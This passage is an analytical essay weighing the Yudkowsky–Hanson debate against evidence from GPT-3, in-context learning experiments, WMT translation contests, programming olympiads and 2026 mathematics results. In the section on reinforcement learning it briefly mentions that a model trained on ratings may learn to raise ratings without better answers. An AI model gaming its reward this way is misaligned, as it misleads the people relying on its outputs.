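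The letter puzzles are harder to explain as recognition alone, because GPT-3 almost always failed them when given only an instruction. Still, its hundreds of gigabytes of training text could have included similar puzzles. Researchers need to know everything in a network's training data to find out whether it can learn something new from its prompt.

### How varied training can produce a general procedure

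*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay about GPT-3, explains why a network trained on many tasks might do well at first by memorizing each one, but later do better with a more general method. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs to represent the procedure for addition, so early in training, storing answers is the easier way to reduce the loss. But the web contains far too many sums to store, so a network that keeps training on them eventually does better by learning the procedure. Similarly, the essay suggests that when tasks are varied enough, learning each one separately is harder than learning how to pick up a task from examples.

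*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on a problem simple enough that the best possible answers could be calculated. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. Each example had eight random inputs, $x$, and an output, $y$, which was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the matching number in $w$, plus some random noise. A prompt held up to 16 examples of the same task. A small network with GPT-2's architecture had to predict each output from the examples before it.

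The researchers controlled how many different tasks, $M$, the network saw in training. It could then predict outputs in two ways. The lookup solution relies on the training tasks:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $w^{(i)}$ is the hidden list for training task $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The formula averages all the lists from training, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples $(x_j, y_j)$ in the prompt. This is the best possible method if every future task is one of the training tasks.

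The general solution, known as ridge regression, ignores the training tasks and calculates the hidden list from the prompt:

$$\hat{w} = \left(X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

In this formula, $X$ is a table of the inputs in the prompt, $y$ is the column of their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the best possible method if the list for a future task is drawn at random in the same way the researchers drew the training lists.

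A version with only one hidden number shows the difference. Suppose training included just two tasks, "multiply by 1" and "multiply by −1", and the prompt gives two examples of "multiply by 2", 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The lookup solution uses "multiply by 1", the closest rule from training, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. With the researchers' noise variance of 0.25, the general solution estimates the multiplier as $10/5.25 \approx 1.9$ and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

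When Raventós and colleagues trained the network on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the lookup solution, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards the general solution. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Giving the network more examples of the same tasks eventually made it rely more on lookup when the number of tasks was below that threshold, but made it better at new tasks when the number was above it. In a smaller network, the change came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

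This is surprising because training never rewarded the network for solving new tasks. Even above the threshold, lookup would have given a slightly lower training loss, but the network learned the general procedure. The threshold only roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

The experiment proves that a network can learn a general procedure from a limited number of tasks, but each new task was another list of numbers from the same random distribution and used the same kind of rule. A network that can find any such rule might still fail at a different kind of puzzle. Raventós and colleagues also cautioned that nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so we can't use their threshold to tell whether GPT-3 was above or below one of its own.

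### Yudkowsky's claim of victory

In a July 2020 demonstration, GPT-3 wrote a working app from a short description. Yudkowsky noted that OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically for this task, and called the case, and the trend behind it, "a substantial victory of my model" over Hanson's. He asked Hanson whether he disagreed that the evidence favored Yudkowsky's model. Hanson doesn't seem to have published an answer.

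GPT-3 had no special training in writing apps, as Yudkowsky correctly said, but its training text almost certainly contained a great deal of code and many programming tutorials. The demonstration was evidence that one network could acquire a skill nobody had specifically trained it for, but not that it could do so without human-written material about that skill.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offered a more precise reading of the claim, while warning that he had read little of the original debate. In his reading, Hanson expected the source code of a general AI to be immensely complex and built by many projects that traded modules, whereas Yudkowsky expected a fairly simple program that one team could write and that would learn its many skills. Hanson had indeed called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and a suitable mathematical design would be enough to create a human-level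 mind. GPT-3 was far from human-level, but OpenAI had got much further by feeding raw data into a simple architecture than that remark suggested.

Hanson also argued that a mind needs "lots of good content", and GPT-3 is a less clear counterexample to this point. Its source code contains very little knowledge, but its weights contain an enormous amount, all of it from human writing. GPT-3 did without content in the sense of modules that engineers build one at a time, but it depended completely on the accumulated knowledge of a civilization.

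In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky went further, saying that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected systems to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that humans can design cars although their brains have no "Car Design Cortex". He added that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more than even he had argued for, and that this put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer".

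In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument that Yudkowsky remembered. The nearest match was Yudkowsky's claim that a machine able to replace a human biologist could also learn other jobs, which concerns breadth but not simplicity. 1a3orn concluded that neither man had been clear enough to claim that events supported him.

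Yudkowsky has held others to a similar standard. In a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he objected that being unsurprised by GPT-2 and GPT-3 in retrospect isn't enough, because it is "important to say it in advance". He gave some credit for those models to Dario Amodei, who had worked on both.

Readers of the review disagreed about whether Hanson or Yudkowsky had been closer to right. One thought it was too kind to Hanson, whose view implied that each skill would need its own engineering and that deep learning couldn't work. Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc supports this reading. Another thought it was too kind to Yudkowsky and would have fully conceded Hanson's point about human content, because the most useful AI systems rely so heavily on imitating human experts. The two objections are compatible, since the first is about how much separate engineering a general system needs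 and the second is about where its knowledge comes from.

### Breadth after GPT-3

GPT-3 was strong evidence for the breadth claim. Brown and colleagues tested one network, with fixed weights, on more than two dozen sets of language tasks, and it did something useful on most of them. If Hanson had been right that AI would consist of many tools that are not fully general, one would have expected translation, trivia and arithmetic to need separate systems, or at least separately designed parts. Yudkowsky deserves credit for stating the breadth claim years earlier, against informed opposition.

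How far GPT-3 bears out the earlier predictions depends on how well we require it to perform in each domain. It matches the best specialised system on only two of the nine tests in the table, but it does about as well as an older fine-tuned model such as BERT-Large on many more. GPT-3 showed that one system could handle many language tasks, but all of these tests used text, and the classical theorists had in mind machines that could do most of what people do.

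### Architecture against content

There is much less support for the claim that breadth comes more from a general learning method than from accumulated content. The GPT-3 paper varied only the size of the model and the regression experiment varied the training data, so each provides part of a fair test.

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on the same amount of text from the same sources. Only the largest was reliable at even two-digit arithmetic. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right about half the time. All eight had essentially the same design, so the largest model's extra ability came from its size and the computing power needed to train it. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, participants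 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. This would have been even more remarkable to someone who believed Yudkowsky's estimate that an old desktop computer could run a human-level mind.

Raventós and colleagues trained the same network architecture on task sets of varying diversity, and that diversity alone determined whether it memorized or generalized. The experiment shows that one architecture can produce a narrow system or a more general one, depending on what it learns from. It does not show that human knowledge in particular is essential, because the tasks were lists of random numbers.

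A comparison with AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky's favourite evidence from 2017, supports the same conclusion. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, training GPT-3 took only about twice as much computing power as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and could only play Go, while GPT-3 used a huge amount of human writing and could do dozens of tasks. The two systems also differed in design and training objective, so this isn't a clean test, but a large difference in computing power can't be the reason GPT-3 was so much broader.

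The evidence on architecture is thinner. One of the review's readers imagined sending the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, back to 2008. The reader thought researchers would have got a long way with the hardware of the time, or would soon have built better hardware once they knew what to run on it. That may be right, and a worse design might have wasted most of GPT-3's training text. But the thought experiment only shows that architecture is necessary, not that it matters more than data or computing power.

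Yudkowsky's remark that GPT-3 was simpler than he had argued for vindicates him less than he suggested. If a plain design can get so far by learning from a vast amount of text, that counts against Hanson's many specialized modules, but also against Yudkowsky's view that a good architecture would need deep insights. It means more of the ability came from the text and the computing power, which Hanson had given most of the credit.

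One simple learning method can absorb knowledge from many domains without engineers building something new for each. Yudkowsky was right about this important point, which Hanson underestimated. But Yudkowsky also expected human content to matter little once the method was good enough, and GPT-3 does not support that.

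## Translation: general models against purpose-built translators

GPT-3's translation scores in 2020 varied widely by language. Translation is still a good test of generality, because researchers had spent years building translation-only systems, and human judges compare such systems with general models in an annual competition.

### How a purpose-built translator learns

A purpose-built neural translator learns from sentences paired with human translations, often taken from parliamentary records or film subtitles. Its encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a list of numbers that reflects the token and the words around it. Its decoder then uses these numbers to produce the translation one token at a time, giving most weight to the source words that matter for the next token.

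Training minimizes this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, with $n$ tokens, and $y$ is the human translation, with $m$ tokens. This is the same as the pretraining loss, except that each prediction also depends on $x$. Suppose the pair is "Les vaches mangent de l'herbe" and "Cows eat grass". After "Cows eat", a plain text predictor must divide its probability among "grass", "hay" and other foods. The decoder also receives "herbe" as input, so it can put nearly all of its probability on "grass".

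This method's weakness is that it needs text paired with its translation. A hundred languages make 9,900 translation directions, and most of them have hardly any paired text. Developers can train one encoder and decoder on many languages together, but the resulting model can still only translate.

### How a general model learns to translate

A general model learns to write Kazakh mostly from Kazakh text and English mostly from English text. It uses the same weights for both, so what it learns from one language, such as the fact that cows eat grass, can transfer to the other and help it predict text there. The model still has to connect the words of the two languages, and translations on web pages help with that. Developers can add paired sentences in later training, but they need far fewer because the model already knows both languages.

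If transfer works, a model should translate fairly well even between languages that seldom appear together in its training data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested many systems in all 1,056 directions between 33 languages for *Hy-MT3*, a report on a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent. Qwen3.8-Max, a general model from Alibaba, averaged 92.1 out of 100 when one of the languages was English and 89.9 when neither was English or Chinese, as with Khmer and Hebrew. But the makers of the leading models don't publish how much paired text they use, so outsiders can't tell how much of this performance comes from transfer.

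### The WMT competitions

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition called a shared task. The organisers collect recent texts, which the competing systems are unlikely to have seen in training, and people judge the translations. Their 2023 report was titled *LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet* (LLMs are large language models). General models first led in 2024, and that year's report was titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

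*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024) describes the 2024 test, which covered 11 language pairs and three to five kinds of text. The organisers added translations from eight LLMs and four online services to those submitted by teams. Professional annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each faulty stretch of text and then scoring the translation from 0 to 100.

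By then the best systems were already hard to tell apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a sample of the 2024 translations from eight systems. The original ESA scores separated them into only two groups, one containing seven of the eight. A more discriminating procedure found seven groups and also showed that machine translations were more accurate than the human ones.

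In 2025 the organisers deliberately chose harder texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems, 36 of them submitted by teams, across 30 language pairs. People judged the translations for about half of the pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was the best system overall and won 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs.

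Most of the teams had also started from an LLM, usually retraining it for translation. The best system among the smaller, openly released models was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised model from Tencent. It ranked first in automatic scoring for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Developers often use automatic scores to train and select their models, so a model's scores can rise without its translations getting better.

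The 2026 test covered 23 language pairs, and WMT (2026) planned to have judges compare several translations of the same text. Each text came with instructions, such as keeping a web page's formatting or preserving slang like "tbh", and ignoring them counted as an error. This rule favours models that can follow written instructions, which a traditional encoder-decoder model cannot do without special training.

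Some of the 2026 entries retrained a general model and others used one as it was. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes retraining a general Qwen model of 14 billion weights for translation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, entered every translation direction without any retraining. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each text and revise it seven times, then had Gemini compare the versions in pairs and pick a winner.

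*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries automatically across 21 language pairs. The general model GPT-5.5 had an average rank of 4.6, close to that of the best machine entry. People who corrected machine translations had the best average rank, 1.3, while people who translated from scratch averaged 13.3. Given what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT, an automatic ranking is only weak evidence of who won.

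*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from an entry that human judges scored. The entry used seven models to translate the test texts and automatic scores to choose one translation of each. TranslateGemma, which Google built for translation, was chosen most often, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but human judges preferred the general models. Where the chosen translations came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the entry matched the strongest competitors; elsewhere it fell as much as 17 ESA points behind. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of generality from that of size, because the two general models are probably much larger than the other five, which had only 7 to 32 billion weights.

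### Well-resourced and poorly resourced languages

A single ranking hides large differences between languages. Zheng and colleagues compared a better-resourced group of languages with 64 languages that have less text available, using FLORES-200, a set of sentences that people have translated into about 200 languages. An open model from OpenAI graded translations to and from English, and the table shows its scores out of 100. The first three models in the table wrote out their reasoning before translating, and the others answered directly.

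| System | Type | Better-resourced languages | Lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | General, small | 83.6 | 56.4 |
| Hy-MT3-30B | Specialised | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| Hy-MT2-30B | Specialised | 90.9 | 67.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | Specialised | 87.5 | 78.4 |

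The best general models are slightly ahead of the best specialised one, but a gap of a point or two means little. Zheng and colleagues asked ten professional annotators to score the same translations, and the scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. AI judges are more consistent but may be biased. On the better-resourced languages, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first under a scoring method that used the model itself as one of two judges, and fourth under the method in the table.

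The groups are also rough, since the better-resourced one includes Khmer and Burmese while the other includes Swedish and Greek. The division largely follows which languages Tencent's previous model, Hy-MT2, supported, which makes the two Tencent rows a useful experiment. Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 are the same size, but Tencent trained only Hy-MT3 to translate the 64 extra languages. Hy-MT3 scored almost 20 points higher than Hy-MT2 on those languages, but only half a point higher on the languages both models supported. Other improvements in training would probably have helped both groups, so most of the gain must have come from adding the languages.

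Hy-MT2 scored 67.4 even though its makers had not trained it to translate those languages. Smaller versions with 7 billion and 1.8 billion weights scored 44 and 30. This suggests that a larger model can do more with languages outside its translation training, though its pretraining probably included some text in them.

Larger general models' scores also drop less when text is scarce. Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models, scored 27 points lower on the lower-resource group than on the better-resourced one. The gap was 9 points for the largest Gemma 4 model in the comparison, which has 31 billion weights, and 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

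Another predictor is whether the language has a neighbour with far more text. In the experiment by Kanojia and colleagues, 54 of the 198 translations first chosen for Kazakh were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian, and for Armenian 14 were, nearly all in Russian. Similarity between the languages can't fully explain these errors, since Kazakh is a Turkic language and Armenian has its own alphabet. The models produced fluent text in a language they handled better, and the automatic scorers rated it highly because it was fluent.

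Automatic scores are least trustworthy for the languages with the least text. Zheng and colleagues also tested translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 by one scoring method and 72 by the other, although the two methods had differed by only about 3 points on the languages with more text.

For the smallest languages, some researchers still use methods that predate general models. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists a system built from dictionaries and translation rules for Northern Sámi, an Indigenous language of northern Scandinavia.

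### A mistranslated headline

Even in Chinese and English, which have more text than almost any other languages, translators can produce fluent sentences that are wrong. Zheng and colleagues give this example from a sports headline, with the error in bold:

- Chinese: 夏雨雨感动无数国人
- Hy-MT2: "**The summer rains** touched the hearts of countless Chinese people"
- Hy-MT3: "Xia Yuyu Moved Countless Chinese People"

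夏雨雨 is a person's name. The first character is a common surname that also means "summer", and the other two each mean "rain". Hy-MT2 translated each character correctly as a word but didn't render the whole as a name. Someone who reads only the English would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The hydraulics translator of the 1970s had a similar problem because its rules also depended on knowing what words referred to. Newer models still make such errors, but less often. In 5,000 samples of real-world text, AI judges found at least one mistranslation in 56% of Hy-MT2's outputs and 32% of Hy-MT3's. Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems of 2025 still had trouble with specialist terms, nonstandard writing and, in some languages, choosing the right grammatical gender.

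### Breadth and its source

Translation strongly supports the breadth claim. In 2025 a model that also writes programs and answers medical questions beat 36 entries submitted specifically for translation. Most of the teams had stopped building translators from scratch and started from a general model, which is hard to reconcile with a future of separately built tools.

Specialised models still have a place, mainly because they need less computing. Averaged over four tests, Hy-MT3 scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max when both answered directly, while using less than a thirtieth of the computing per translation. In a human evaluation of video game translation, Hy-MT3 made terminology errors in 0.08% of samples, compared with 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tencent, which makes Hy-MT3, ran both comparisons, but a company with one repetitive job would plausibly want a small model trained for it.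 Drexler's forecast of many limited services fits this part of the market.

The evidence on the source claim is more mixed. In its favour, one learning method now covers about a hundred languages without hand-written grammars like those the Montreal group wrote for English and French. But a single model uses the same architecture and the same learning rule for Swedish as for Kazakh, so neither can explain by itself why it translates one better than the other. Some languages may be harder to learn, but the comparison of Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 shows how much depends on the training text, which is the accumulated content that Hanson emphasized. The largest models lose much less translation quality when text is scarce, which suggests that size and computing power can make up for some of the missing content.

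## Programming and mathematics: general models against specialised ones

Automatic scores for translation can be misleading, because a fluent mistranslation may score well. Programming and much of mathematics are easier to check. A computer can run a program on test cases, compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or verify a proof line by line. Developers have used such checks both to build specialised systems and to train general models, so both can be tested on the same problems. But the checks also make the results harder to interpret, because a model's skill may come more from practice on checked problems than from general ability.

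### A contest system and its successor

OpenAI's Codex, an early language model for code, was good at writing short Python programs, and it powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. DeepMind built AlphaCode for competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to solve unfamiliar problems within a time limit. AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem, then picked ten to submit using a selection procedure its engineers had designed. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests.

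In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested whether a language model still needed hand-made strategies like AlphaCode's. It started with o1, a general model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI then made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The later model o3 had more reasoning training but no hand-made contest strategy. It was also a general product, which OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* presents as a model for coding, mathematics, science and visual perception.

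The 2024 olympiad had six problems worth 600 points in total. Each problem has several subtasks, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. OpenAI designed o1-ioi's strategy around these rules:

1. The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and generated 10,000 programs for it.
2. The model wrote code to produce 256 random test inputs for each subtask, along with code to check that the inputs were valid.
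3. The system ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped together those that gave identical outputs. Correct programs should agree with one another, while wrong ones often fail in different ways.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned estimate of each program's quality and penalties for failing tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted the top program from the top group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest.

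In the live contest o1-ioi scored 213 points, about average for a human contestant. Picking 50 programs at random would have scored 156, so the strategy added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The system had written programs good enough for gold, but the strategy did not reliably select them.

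OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 396. This time the researchers didn't split the problems into subtasks. They generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned to check its own work. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their outputs on small inputs. This did part of what OpenAI's engineers had designed the grouping procedure to do.

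OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests show how much each kind of help contributed. A higher rating means a stronger competitor.

| System | Help designed for programming contests | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | None | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | Extra training on programming | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi | The same, plus a filter for programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
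| o1-ioi | The same, plus the full selection strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | None | 2724 | 99.8 |

The filter and selection strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, three times as much as the extra training added. But o3 got a higher rating without them.

The comparison shows that a general model can overtake a specialised one, but not exactly why, because o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi and, for the olympiad test, more recent training data. o3 might have scored even higher with the old strategy added. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used similar methods with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. With these methods, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight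 model to reach gold level at the olympiad, in the 2025 contest. Hand-made strategies can therefore still make up for a weaker model.

o3 succeeded without a contest strategy, but it had almost certainly practised programming. How much its success supports the classical theorists depends on what a model learns from such practice.

### Practice on answers a computer can check

The practice on automatically checked problems that forms part of post-training is a kind of reinforcement learning. A single problem shows how it works.

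Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, which add up to 533. But this counts the 66 multiples of 15 twice, so the correct answer is 467. The model makes eight attempts, of which two give 467 and six give 533. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training program then changes the model's weights in this direction:

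$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(r_i-\bar r\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $a_i$ is the full text of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward, $G$ is the number of attempts and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make attempt $i$ more probable. The two correct attempts get a factor of $1-0.25=0.75$, and the six wrong ones get $0-0.25=-0.25$. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote in the correct attempts, including the step that subtracts the multiples of 15.

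The model learns very little from a single problem, and the update also reinforces irrelevant details of wording. Over many problems, though, the habits that keep earning rewards are the ones that generally help, such as checking for double counting. Nobody has to describe these habits to the model. According to OpenAI, o3's practice of testing a fast program against a slow one emerged this way.

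Under this formula, the weights don't change if all eight attempts fail, because every reward equals the average. The model can learn only from problems it solves at least occasionally, so this kind of practice depends on what it learned in pretraining.

Training a model on checked answers works best where checking is quick and easy. A computer can compare two numbers or run a short program almost instantly, so developers can repeat the cycle a huge number of times. But it may take months to find out whether a treatment helped a patient, and readers disagree about which of two poems is better. Developers can have people or other models rate such answers, but the model being trained may then learn to get higher ratings without giving better answers. We should therefore expect models trained in this way to become unusually capable at programming and mathematics. In a March 2026 conversation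 published by OpenAI, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, thought AI could help with many less prominent mathematical problems, especially where answers can be checked reliably, but that frontier research still depended on human judgment.

Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Most research mathematics also requires a proof, which has no single number to compare. One solution is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step.

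### From AlphaProof to olympiad gold

DeepMind built AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. It combined a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, which succeeded AlphaGo Zero and mastered several board games. AlphaProof treated each proof step as a move in a game, with Lean providing the rules. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and another specialised DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The similarity to board games still impressed mathematicians. *Our Days Are Numbered*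 (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, reports that Lev Reyzin, paraphrasing another researcher at a conference in January 2025, described proofs as "amenable to chess techniques".

Later in 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold level with a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. Each solved five of the six problems without a separate system for geometry, scoring 35 points.

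OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Google used a version of its general model Gemini but gave it some specialised help, including further training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and advice on approaching olympiad problems. Google's entry was still far more general than AlphaProof, which could only write formal proofs. But like o1-ioi, it was a general model that its makers had prepared for a particular contest.

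General models can now also write formal proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof does. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's commercial models, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version of the proof.

### The research results of 2026

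Olympiad problems have known solutions and follow familiar patterns. Open research problems are a harder test because they have no known solutions for a model to have memorised.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about $2n$ pairs, since most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair contains two points. A spacing of one-fifth of a unit gives about $6n$ pairs, since most points are then one unit from 12 others. There are 12 because a point three steps across and four up is as far away as a point five steps along a row.

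With well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$ as the grid gets larger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model replaced the whole-number grid with more complicated structures from algebraic number theory, and proved that for infinitely many values of $n$ there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

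This proof is the clearest case of a general model doing important mathematics. OpenAI said it came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics, set up to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. Researchers had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

The proof also shows how existing knowledge can contribute to a discovery. Algebraic number theorists already knew the tools, but few people expected them to help with this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggested that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. A model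 trained on extensive work in both fields has an advantage over a specialist in one of them, but it still has to find the connection and complete the argument.

OpenAI's later results came faster, but it disclosed less about how general the underlying models were. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits an internal version of Astra, which the company later sold as a general model. The ten results came from fields as different as group theory and quantum complexity, and the tokens needed to find them would have cost customers roughly $2,000.

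The fluid problem took much greater resources. OpenAI used a new model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and about 10,000 copies worked at once in the group that found the proof. People helped direct the work by giving groups different versions of the problem, moving copies from other problems to this one and passing useful ideas between groups. The result is partly due to this larger system, so it is weaker evidence of what a single model can do.

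In October OpenAI tried the same model on about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that this rules out another team of 10,000. The model solved or made progress on 372 problems, about 9%. It fully solved 63% of those and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions to conjectures. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

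Later that month came OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced proofs of two more major results. One settled the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The other refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The puzzle gives $n$ variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and asks whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as

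$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards, using an unreleased version of its general model Claude.

It is reasonable to count these later results as the work of general models. OpenAI said it was working to release the model behind the October 6 results, and it announced the two later results together with one in quantum field theory. But the unit distance proof is the only result for which OpenAI explicitly said the model had no special mathematical training. Outsiders don't know how much of the newer models' training was mathematics.

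The results fit Yudkowsky's bundling claim, that human-level skill in a demanding job will come only with the ability to learn many others. A general model produced the unit distance proof, which OpenAI considers the first time AI had solved, on its own, a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. But this is weak evidence that a narrow system could not have done the same. DeepMind's two specialised systems together came within a point of an olympiad gold medal when general models were much worse at mathematics, and the large companies have since put most of their effort into general models. We don't know how far equally well-funded successors to those systems would have got.

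### Whether mathematical practice helps elsewhere

If practising mathematics also makes a model better at law or biology, that practice is building something like the general ability that Yudkowsky described. Otherwise, developers will have to arrange separate practice for every domain.

OpenAI found some transfer within programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems such as bugs in large existing programs, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, with no special strategy. Skill at contest puzzles and at practical software work therefore improved together. But both are programming, and OpenAI may have trained o3 on similar software tasks.

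In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) took more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics and tested them on other reasoning tasks, including science questions, coding, planning and logic. They also tested them on tasks that need little reasoning, such as holding a conversation about a passage and following instructions. Their "Transferability Index" compares a model's gains on these tasks with its gains in mathematics, both measured against the model it was built from. If a model improved by 40% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere, for example, a quarter of the gain carried over. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks.

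To find out why only some models improved at other tasks, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning generally carried over to other domains, while imitation often damaged abilities the model already had. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which changes its way of writing less than copying someone else's solutions does.

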